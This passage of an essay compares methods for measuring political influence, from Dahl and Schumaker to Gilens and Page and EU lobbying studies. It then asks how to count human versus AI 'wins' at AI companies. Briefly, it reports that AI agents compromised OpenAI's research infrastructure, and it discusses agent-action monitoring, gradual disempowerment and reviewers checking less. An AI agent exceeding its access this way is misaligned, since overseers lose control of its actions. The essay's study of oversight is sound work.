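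Schumaker also compiled win-loss records for different groups of people. He counted an issue only if majorities of the two groups being compared wanted opposite outcomes and the difference was statistically significant. This is close to Dahl's 1958 test for a ruling elite, applied to whole sections of the town. Among participants, those who cared most about low taxes won ten contests against those who cared most about better services, lost one and tied one. Middle-class participants won seven and lost two, while upper-class participants won three, lost five and tied one. The lower class won two, lost five and tied one. A count of individual successes like Dahl's wouldn't show this unless the researcher also knew what all the losers had wanted.

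### From getting one's way to having power

The table's last column shows Schumaker's attempt to separate power from agreement. He used multiple regression, which estimates how much the outcome changes with one group's support when the other groups' support stays the same. The representatives' figure of 0.62 means that a rise of one standard deviation in their support went with a rise of 0.62 standard deviations in the outcome score.

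Only the representatives' figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The group leaders' figure falls from 0.48 to 0.01, because when they won, representatives and citizens had almost always agreed with them. Schumaker concluded that only representatives had much direct power in Lawrence, and that everyone else depended on persuading them or happening to agree with them.

This approach handles the chameleon better than counting wins does, but 28 issues (he left one out of this analysis) are very few for separating the influence of six groups with overlapping opinions. The notables' 0.31 is larger than the citizens' 0.26, but the sample is too small to show that either differs from zero. This does not show that the notables had no influence.

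A more basic difficulty is that influence usually works through officials. Suppose the Merchant persuades four members of the town council to oppose the business tax, and they defeat it. If a researcher holds the council's opinion constant, the Merchant will seem to have had no effect, because he acted only through the council. Schumaker knew this and called it indirect influence. He found a correlation of 0.65 between group pressure and representatives' preferences, which could arise either because groups persuaded representatives or because the two already thought alike.

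His regression therefore tests only whether outcomes followed other people's wishes when those differed from the representatives' own judgement. Outcomes seldom followed such wishes. He found no issue on which representatives ignored both their own judgement and most citizens to please notables, administrators or activists.

Even that depends on representatives knowing what their own judgement was. When two commissioners wanted to dismiss the city manager and two wanted to keep him, Marci Francisco had the deciding vote. She had complaints about him but knew that voting to dismiss him would have made her very unpopular. She settled for keeping him and reviewing his work regularly. Schumaker accepted her account that this was her own view of what the city needed, but he admitted that in such cases representatives may not be sure whether they followed their own judgement or gave in to pressure.

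One could reconstruct how notables got their way in a particular case. When the city considered an ordinance called Lifeline, some of them organised a charity, Warm Hearts, as an alternative. The charity helped convince wavering commissioners that the ordinance was unnecessary, so the notables defeated it without campaigning against it. Dahl's students might have found this through interviews, but nobody could find it in a correlation.

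Schumaker also compared the records of 54 groups. The Chamber of Commerce won 67% of its 16 issues, development companies won 28% of their seven, and the East Lawrence neighbourhood association won 25% of its eight. Groups with more upper-class members won somewhat more often, with a correlation of 0.19. When he controlled for other factors, the correlation fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The best predictor of defeat was asking for a special benefit at public expense.

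That finding doesn't fully clear Lawrence of bias. Schumaker reported that groups made up largely of lower-class people, women or minorities were more likely to ask for such benefits, presumably because they needed them more. Taking their requests into account may explain why they lost, but it doesn't show that they lost fairly. Schumaker warned that an inequality can be explained and still be unjust.

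### Gilens and Page on federal policy

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a similar analysis with far more cases. It covered 1,779 proposed changes in US federal policy that national surveys had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile (a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars). They checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

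For interest groups they relied on *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies, together with ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They scored how these groups lined up on each proposal as

$$\ln(F + \tfrac{1}{2}f + 1) - \ln(O + \tfrac{1}{2}o + 1),$$

where $F$ and $f$ are the numbers strongly and somewhat in favour, and $O$ and $o$ the numbers strongly and somewhat opposed. The logarithms make each extra group count for less. With nobody opposed, a second strong supporter adds 0.41 to the score, and an eleventh adds only 0.09.

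When Gilens and Page looked at average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups separately, each group seemed to get what it wanted. When they put all three in the same model, the standardised effect of average citizens fell to 0.01, compared with 0.21 for affluent citizens and 0.16 for interest groups.

| | Chance of adoption with low support | Chance with high support |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
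| Affluent citizens (20% or 80% in favour) | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups (strongly against or strongly for) | 16% | 47% |

Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial influence of their own on federal policy, and that average citizens have little or none. Average citizens still often get the policies they want, because affluent Americans often want the same ones. This is what Barry meant by luck, which is getting what you want without causing it.

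Their list of cases partly solves the problem of unrecorded defeats. Pollsters may ask about a policy that Congress never votes on, and if the policy isn't adopted, it still counts as a loss for the people who wanted it. A list of decisions Congress took would omit that loss. But pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news, so ideas that nobody dared to raise are still missing.

Gilens and Page chose their interest groups partly by reputation, a method pluralists had criticized Hunter for using. They had evidence that it worked tolerably well. In another project on 98 issues, a simple count of reputedly powerful groups correlated at 0.73 with a much more careful index of the resources on each side.

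### The argument over the average citizen

The opinions of average and affluent Americans have a correlation of about 0.78 across the 1,779 proposals, so a model has to separate the two groups' influence using the fairly small part of their opinions that differs. Critics focused on this overlap. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about nine proposals in ten. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

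If a coin toss had settled each of those 185 disagreements, one side would have been at least that far ahead nearly half the time. So a count of wins, the kind of evidence Dahl used, gives hardly any sign that the affluent were more powerful.

This doesn't refute Gilens and Page, because a count of majorities ignores how large each majority is. If 55% of the middle and 85% of the affluent favour a policy, the count treats the two groups as agreeing, while the regression uses the difference in their support. The government also tends to leave things as they are. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Whichever group opposes a change will therefore usually win, which can hide a difference in influence.

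Peter Enns also objected in 2015 that the policies the middle supports most are usually the ones the affluent support most, even when the levels of support differ. Policy therefore ends up about where it would if the government followed the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied that this was democracy by coincidence, which isn't enough for citizens who want some say when their interests diverge from those of the affluent.

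Enns and Gilens could both be right, since they were answering different questions. Enns mainly asked whether average Americans get policies they like, and Gilens asked whether their preferences cause those policies. The critics have made it hard to believe a precise estimate of nearly zero for the average citizen's influence, but they haven't shown that the average citizen has as much influence as the affluent. The two groups' opinions are so similar that more surveys of the same kind might not settle the question.

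Another reason for caution is that the model's three measures together account for only about 7% of the variation in which policies the government adopted. Gilens and Page thought that better measures of the very rich and of interest groups would show more influence for both. That is plausible, because the preferences of the top 2% of earners were closer to those of the top 10% than to the average. But some of the unexplained variation may come from officials' own judgement, which had the largest effect in Lawrence and isn't in the model.

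### Lobbying in the European Union

People who study lobbyists in the European Union have the same trouble telling influence from agreement. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Andreas Dür, 2008) compares their three main methods.

Process tracing is the method closest to Dahl's reconstruction of decisions. The researcher tries to follow each step from a group's demand to the final policy. Maria Green Cowles did this for the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the way for the single market. She showed that the Round Table had access to the main decision-makers, that its ideas appeared in their decisions, and that its campaign was well timed.

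Dür thought process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because a missing step in such a chain may only mean that the lobbying took place in private. Researchers also disagree about how much influence counts as a lot. In one case study, an oil companies' forum opposed a European fund to pay for damage from oil spills, and the EU didn't create one. The study's author thought the forum had not been very influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought a group that gets what it wants should count as highly influential. His reading seems too generous, since a group may get what it wants for reasons other than its own influence.

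Researchers measure attributed influence by asking people who is influential, as Hunter did. This is fairly easy and can cover every channel of influence, including elections and businesses' decisions about where to invest. But people have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own importance. On European trade policy, campaigning organisations complain that business has all the influence, and business lobbyists complain about the campaigners.

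Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each group wanted, as Schumaker did. It can pick up secret influence, since the result should show in the policy however the group achieved it. Dür thought it would probably overestimate influence, because other causes may have brought the outcome close to what a group wanted. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz tried to reduce this problem in a study of 15 European legislative proposals. They took the distance between a group's ideal and its government's initial position, and subtracted the distance between that ideal and the government's final position.

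The business tax in the invented town shows how much influence scores depend on the starting point. Suppose the Merchant wants a tax of $1,000, the Parents want $4,000 and the Mayor wants $5,000, and the council adopts $2,000.

| | Distance from outcome | Gain, starting from a draft of $5,000 | Gain, starting from no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | $1,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Parents | $2,000 | −$1,000 | $2,000 |
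| Mayor | $3,000 | −$3,000 | $2,000 |

Dahl's rule would give the Mayor a success here and the Merchant nothing. The Merchant ranks first by distance and by gain measured from the Mayor's draft. If gain is measured from no tax at all, the Merchant gained nothing, and the Mayor and the Parents gained equally. Each version makes a different comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the Mayor had expected trouble and proposed $2,000 without ever writing the $5,000 draft, a researcher would measure from $2,000 and find that nobody had gained anything.

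Dür also suggested paired comparisons. The researcher takes every pair of actors and gives a point to the one whose wishes were closer to the outcome, or half a point to each if they tie. (The inequality in Dür's printed formula points the other way, but his description makes clear what he meant.) In this example the Merchant gets two points, the Parents one and the Mayor none. The researcher then has to decide whether each point was due to influence, which brings back the judgements the numbers were supposed to replace. The work also grows quickly, since $n$ actors make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 780 for 40 actors. Actors with extreme wishes score badly even if they moved the outcome a long way.

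Since process tracing and preference attainment tend to err in opposite directions, Dür recommended combining them. Schneider and Baltz added case studies to their calculations, and Dür and Dirk De Bièvre combined a survey with process tracing to study campaigning organisations. Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren had proposed a more systematic version in 1999, which compares a group's own view of its influence, other participants' views and the researcher's analysis. If a bank claims to have stopped a project, the officials agree, and their letters confirm it, the three together are much better evidence than any one alone. But the researcher still has to decide which source to believe when they disagree, and checking all three for every case leaves time for fewer cases.

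Dür also wanted much larger studies. An American project on the 98 issues already mentioned had found that a group's money only weakly predicted success, and that business was only slightly more successful than others. In a 2015 European study of 70 legislative proposals, Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall found that business did worse than citizens' groups. But they measured success, which is not the same as influence. Business was often defending existing rules against new regulation, and a firm that turns a very costly law into a fairly costly one can have a lot of influence and still end up far from what it wanted.

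### Which problems are left

Three of the methods help address the problem that a group can win without having power, but none gives a general way to weight issues against each other. Schumaker gave Lawrence's research park the same weight as its rules on drug paraphernalia, and Gilens and Page counted every survey question once. Dür noticed a related problem with preference attainment, which is that a group that wins on only 20% of issues may have won on all the ones it cared about. Researchers could ask each group how much it cares about each issue, but that is hard to do for many cases, and what matters most to a lobby isn't always what matters most to the public.

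| Method | Shared credit | Unequal weight | Unrecorded defeats | Winning without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl's count | Researcher has to assign it | No | No | No |
| Syracuse lists | Avoids it by listing people, not successes | No | No | No, because it doesn't record who won |
| Schumaker | Partly, by comparing kinds of people | No, but records partial wins | Partly, by asking people who took no part, on issues that arose | Partly, but misses influence through officials |
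| Gilens and Page | Partly, by estimating separate effects | No | Partly, by including proposals that never reached a vote | Partly, but opinions overlap too much for a precise answer |
| Process tracing | Yes, where the evidence is good | Researcher's judgement | Only if someone left a trace | Yes, for a few cases at a time |
| Attributed influence | Left to informants | Left to informants | Partly, if informants know of dropped plans | No, because it measures beliefs |
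| Preference attainment | Avoids it by scoring closeness | Only with data on what each group cares about | Partly, but misses proposals that were stopped early | Only if the researcher can rule out other causes |

Process tracing does best on the two problems that are hardest for a count, but only where the evidence survives. It also produces no ranking. A researcher who wants a ranking could use preference attainment for all the issues and process tracing for a random sample of them. If the group that wins most caused few of its wins in the sample, its place in the ranking is probably due to luck.

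## What would a count of human and AI wins measure?

Every ranking so far has compared people with other people. At some companies, AI systems now draft most software changes, so a researcher could follow Dahl's procedure there and count how often people and AI systems each succeeded.

The main reason to count wins is the worry that people could lose influence slowly. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even small, steady advances in AI, without a single great breakthrough or a hostile AI system, could wear away people's influence over the systems that run society. They say this could end in an existential catastrophe, from which humanity would never recover. Such a loss would have no obvious date, so repeated measurements would help people notice it, and Kulveit and colleagues call for more data collection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique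 of such scenarios, says they all assume that AI will keep improving without interruption. A count of wins couldn't test that assumption, but it might show whether influence has already started to shift.

A drawback of the count is that it would put all people on the same side. The Mayor, the Merchant and the Parents in the invented town are all human, so humans had every success that year, but the Parents had none. Humans could therefore have a perfect score even if most people had no influence.

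### Can a system win if it doesn't want anything?

The Merchant wanted to stop the business tax and did. An AI system that drafts a letter on request may not want anything, and it is odd to say the system won when the person sends the letter. Preference attainment and Nagel's definition of power both start from a participant's preferences, so neither applies to a system that has none.

Dahl's $M$ is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on what anyone intends. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI system to build a web page that takes payments, without saying which payment company to use. The system picks one, and she accepts the page. If she would have picked a different company herself, the system has changed what happened, whether or not it had any aim. If the system picks the same company for thousands of shopkeepers like her, that company gets a lot of business that would have gone elsewhere.

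The shopkeeper got the page she asked for and may not care who handles the payments, so calling this a defeat for her would be misleading. The choice of payment company might not reflect the system's own influence either. If the company that trained the system had steered it towards one payment company, most of the credit should go to the people who decided that.

There are also real conflicts, in which a system does something people don't want. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with heavy restrictions. A researcher can tell that OpenAI wanted a different outcome without knowing whether the agents had aims. But a ledger of requests and approvals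 would probably leave out the agents' actions, since nobody would have approved them, so the researcher would have to find them in security records.

### One hundred requested changes

Most cases are less dramatic. Suppose that people at a company ask for 100 changes to its software in a month. An AI system drafts all of them, and people accept 80 of the drafts and reject 20. The rejections are vetoes, so humans get 20 successes for them. The other 80 depend on who gets the credit for an accepted draft:

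| Credit for an accepted draft | Human successes | AI successes | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the person who asked | 80 + 20 | 0 | 100% |
| To the system that drafted it | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Half to each | 40 + 20 | 40 | 60% |

All three rows cover the same month at the company. They are based on the sponsor, drafter and equal-share rules from the invented town, but the consequences are worse here because there are only two participants and they have the same two jobs every time.

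If $r$ is the fraction of drafts that people reject, the human share is 1 under the first rule, $r$ under the second and $(1+r)/2$ under the third. As long as people make the requests, crediting the requester gives humans 100% however many drafts they reject, so the score can't be used to detect a gradual loss of influence. This rule also has the odd implication that a person who rejects a draft she requested is vetoing her own proposal.

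Crediting the drafter has the opposite fault. The human share is then just the rejection rate, so a system that always produced exactly what people wanted would reduce it to zero and appear to have taken over the company. Splitting the credit gives a human share between the two, but it is still only the rejection rate, rescaled to run from 50% to 100%.

The human share also depends on whether a researcher counts drafts or finished requests. If people ask again after each rejection and accept the second draft, they accept 100 of 120 drafts, and the human share under the drafter rule is 20/120, or 17%. But all 100 finished requests end with an accepted AI draft, so counting requests would put the human share at zero.

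The count of wins does not depend on whether the company could have managed without the system. If a colleague could have drafted each change equally well, the Shapley value, which gives more credit to participants who are harder to replace, would give the system only a sixth of the credit for each accepted change. Humans would then have 87% of the credit overall.

### Counts of code

Software companies have published several figures that people could read as counts of AI wins. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 the company's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

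The unit is a line of code, and every line counts once. The software that attributes lines to Claude misses some that Claude wrote, so the figure is a reasonable lower bound on how much of the code Claude wrote. The remaining 20% or so includes automatically generated code that no person wrote, so the human share is smaller than that.

A count of lines of code shows little about who decided what the code should do. One employee told the company that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Their line count for that period would be zero, although they may have chosen everything Claude worked on. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer overseeing it thought would have taken a person four years. Claude would have more than 800 successes if each fix counted, but the engineer might be credited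 with one if the project were counted as a whole.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that sells software to other businesses. They counted 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before the company merges them. Each pull request counted once, whatever its size. To identify those that came from AI, they relied on a label that the company attached, and they had no control over how it did so.

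By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests had the AI label. After allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-labelled requests were about as likely to be merged as the others. So if the drafter gets the credit, AI systems made roughly nine in ten of the successful changes.

A pull request is a better unit than a line because it is closer to a single decision, but developers can split one change into several requests. They had a reason to do so from June 2025, when the company made merged pull requests per engineer its official target. He and colleagues found that the median request had grown from 35 lines to 61, so splitting doesn't seem to explain the increase in merged requests.

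### Counts of tasks and decisions

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. At level 0 AI has no part in the work, and at level 3 it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works alone. Anthropic put 26% of the work at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at level 5. Claude collaborated or led on more than 90% of the work.

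Someone other than Claude wrote the prompt and supervised, though the word "leads" suggests that Claude was in charge. Under the requester rule humans would still get credit for all of this work, but under the drafter rule they would lose credit for at least the 26%. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, as it noted in its post. The press reports don't give weights for different pieces of work, so it isn't clear how a month's project compares with an afternoon's.

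Anthropic also published a figure that looks like a success rate. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company screens every action its agents take before they carry it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That makes roughly 21,000 vetoes and an AI success rate of 99.998%. But many of these decisions were presumably tiny steps such as opening a file, and software does the screening, since it happens within seconds. Mint reports that a separate system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that only about 50 reach a person.

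OpenAI came closer to measuring how people and agents share control. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The agents often needed help with tasks of this length, but the count treats one small correction the same as ten changes of direction. It also doesn't distinguish whether people stayed out of the remaining tasks because the agent was doing well or because they weren't watching.

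OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. High-level planning made up a minimal share, which fits the company's statement that people still set its research priorities. But tokens measure how much an agent writes, and an agent can recommend cancelling a project in very few words.

A decision by people can also have large effects while adding little to any of these counts. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power OpenAI gave to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers used most of the freed computing power for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. People clearly prevailed if the question was whether to limit Astra, but the decision made little difference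 if the question was whether to slow research down.

### Comparing suggestions

Anthropic has also run something close to a contest between Claude and people, using 129 moments from real work sessions at which a person had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Researchers showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude's next step or the person's was better. The best model's step was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

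The company picked moments when the person had done badly, and warned that the comparison wasn't like for like. When it ran the test on 127 moments when the person had done well, the models won only about 20% of the time. To get an overall figure one would need to know how common each type of moment is. If a fraction $q$ of all moments are of the first type, the AI's win rate is

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q),$$

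which passes 50% only when $q$ is above about 68%. Researchers would have to go astray at more than two moments in three for Claude to come out ahead overall. The same 64% could be part of a losing record or a winning one.

These were also wins on quality, as judged by another copy of the same system, and no researcher had to choose between the two suggestions. A person can have the worse idea and still decide what happens. The test gives evidence about whether people would be wise to take Claude's advice, but it doesn't measure whether they take it.

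### The difference that AI made

A study by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, comes closer to Dahl's $M$ than any of these counts. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to using AI, an estimate it considered very uncertain. If that means 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

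A count of wins leaves out this kind of comparison, but the comparison is about the speed of the work, not who controlled it. METR found that people mostly used the models as assistants and were still in control. A company could double its pace with an assistant that made no decisions.

| Figure | Who or what coded it | Unit | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Anthropic's attribution software | Line of code | None |
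| About 90% of pull requests from AI | The company's own label | Pull request | None |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI research | Anthropic's models, using internal records | Piece of work | Not given in the press reports |
| One agent decision in 47,000 blocked | Anthropic's monitoring software | Agent decision | None |
| People intervened in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | OpenAI's classifier | Task | None, but grouped by length |
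| Claude's next step better in 64% of 129 moments | Another copy of Claude | Selected moment | None |
| Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast | METR, using Anthropic's index of test scores | Rate of improvement | Not a count of decisions |

In several rows an AI system did the coding. That may be reasonable, since nobody could read a billion agent decisions, but people should recode a random sample to see how often they agree with the AI. A good precedent is the count of presidents' veto threats, in which at least two people coded each bill.

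### Why rejections fall

If the AI system drafts everything, the human share under the drafter rule is the rejection rate, so it matters a lot why that rate changes. Suppose 25 of the 100 drafts have a serious fault, reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones, and they reject only those. That gives the 20 rejections in the example. A year later there are only four rejections, which could have happened in either of these ways:

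| | Faulty drafts | Chance of catching a fault | Rejected | Faulty drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| Later, with better drafts | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| Later, with careless reviewers | 25 | 16% | 4 | 21 |

The human share falls from 20% to 4% in both cases. In the first, the company has a better tool and people check it as carefully as before. In the second, people have nearly stopped checking, and 21 faulty changes have gone into the software. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would want to find the second case, but can't use the count to tell it from ordinary progress.

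There is some evidence that people are checking less. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. About half continued to get an approval without comment. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and towards the end of the period studied the company began to approve some changes automatically. In the 100-change example, people accept or reject every draft, but at this company no second person seems to have looked at about a third of the changes.

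He and colleagues cite warnings from earlier research that people tend to rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with what they are supervising. Their own figures on quality are more reassuring. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, didn't become more common as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-labelled change. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed or that take a long time to cause trouble. He and colleagues concluded only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

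The share of pull requests that this company merged went down slightly, from 91% to 85%, so rejections didn't fall. But an unmerged request isn't always a veto, since developers can withdraw their own. More drafts may have been poor, or drafts may have become so easy to produce that developers abandoned more of them.

Anthropic staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less for a year. The company treats this as evidence that Claude's code works, and a test with fixed correctness checks independently supports that. In the test, Claude went from making a program run about three times as fast in May 2025 to about 52 times as fast in April 2026, and this result doesn't depend on anyone noticing mistakes. But the company's measure of success in real work depends partly on whether the user needed to correct anything, so a user who overlooks mistakes would raise the success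 rate. Claude has surely improved, but it is hard to say how much of the fall in corrections this explains.

The simplest way to find out would be to slowly recheck a random sample of accepted drafts. In the example, about one in a hundred accepted drafts would be faulty if the drafts had improved, and more than one in five if the reviewers had become careless.

### Options that nobody raised

Even perfect reviewing only covers the drafts people see. The shopkeeper saw one page with one payment company. If she had asked a local web designer, he might have offered her a choice of two companies or suggested that she didn't need online payments at all. She couldn't reject alternatives she never saw, and a ledger of requests and drafts doesn't include them.

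The same thing can happen earlier, when people decide what to ask for. An engineer may anticipate that the AI system will do badly on certain projects and stop proposing them. She may also never think of a project that a colleague would have mentioned over lunch. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now come to the sessions where other teams help with technical problems, that one team has stopped holding them, and that posts to one of its main support channels have declined. This probably saves everyone time, but if it happened at Anthropic, an index based on workplace messages, like Anthropic's, would lose some of its evidence because people would have fewer recorded conversations about what to do.

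On the other hand, AI systems may bring up options that people would never have considered or had time for. Anthropic says that its staff now do work that wouldn't have happened without AI, such as fixing problems they had put off for years. In Dahl's terms, both the system and the person who chose the work made a difference to whether it happened.

### What a record would need to hold

A count that could separate these cases would need a fuller record of each decision than companies now publish. The shopkeeper's might look like this:

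| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and for what | The shopkeeper, for a page that takes payments |
| What the person wanted before seeing a draft | Her bank's payment service |
| Who drafted it, and what options the draft gave | An AI system, one page using another payment company |
| Who changed it, and how | The shopkeeper changed the colours |
| Who approved it, and how carefully | The shopkeeper, after two minutes |
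| What was at stake | Fees of 2% on all online sales |

With this record, a researcher could apply any of the credit rules and compare the results. Decisions can be weighted by their stakes, so that choosing a payment company counts for more than choosing the colours. The time spent on approval helps show whether anybody was checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. Those figures describe a whole company and would be a useful check on the individual entries.

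The second row is the hardest to fill in and probably the most useful, because it helps to tell influence from agreement. Suppose people in an office write down their own choice in 100 decisions before they see the AI system's. The system agrees with them in 70 decisions, and they switch to its choice in 18 of the other 30. The final decision matches the system's advice 88 times, but the advice changed only 18 decisions. In another office, the system agrees with people in only 10 decisions, and they switch in 78 of the other 90. The final decision again matches the advice 88 times, but the advice changed more than four times as many decisions.

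People who change their decision because the system gave a good reason may be using it well, just as a patient who changes her mind after talking to a doctor hasn't necessarily lost control of her treatment. Recording how the decisions turned out would help researchers see whether people switched mainly when they had been wrong.

Writing down a view first takes time, and people who have done it may be more reluctant to change their view, so it would be better to ask for this in a random sample of decisions than in all of them. In another random sample, the company could withhold the AI's advice and see what people decided alone. This would give a direct estimate of $p_2$, the chance of the same decision without the system. It wouldn't work for jobs that nobody would attempt without AI, such as the four years' worth of fixes, where the comparison is with not doing the job.

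Companies already have some of the data for such a count. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people, using methods meant to protect their privacy. Logs like these can record what someone asked for and what the system wrote, but not what the person would have chosen without it. Publishing them in full would expose private work, so a public ledger of the kind that would suit a town council isn't realistic here.

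An outside body could check the records instead, but it would need the right to report what it found. METR had access to unreleased test results and to Anthropic's staff, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report. Diario Popular reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR warned readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than usual.
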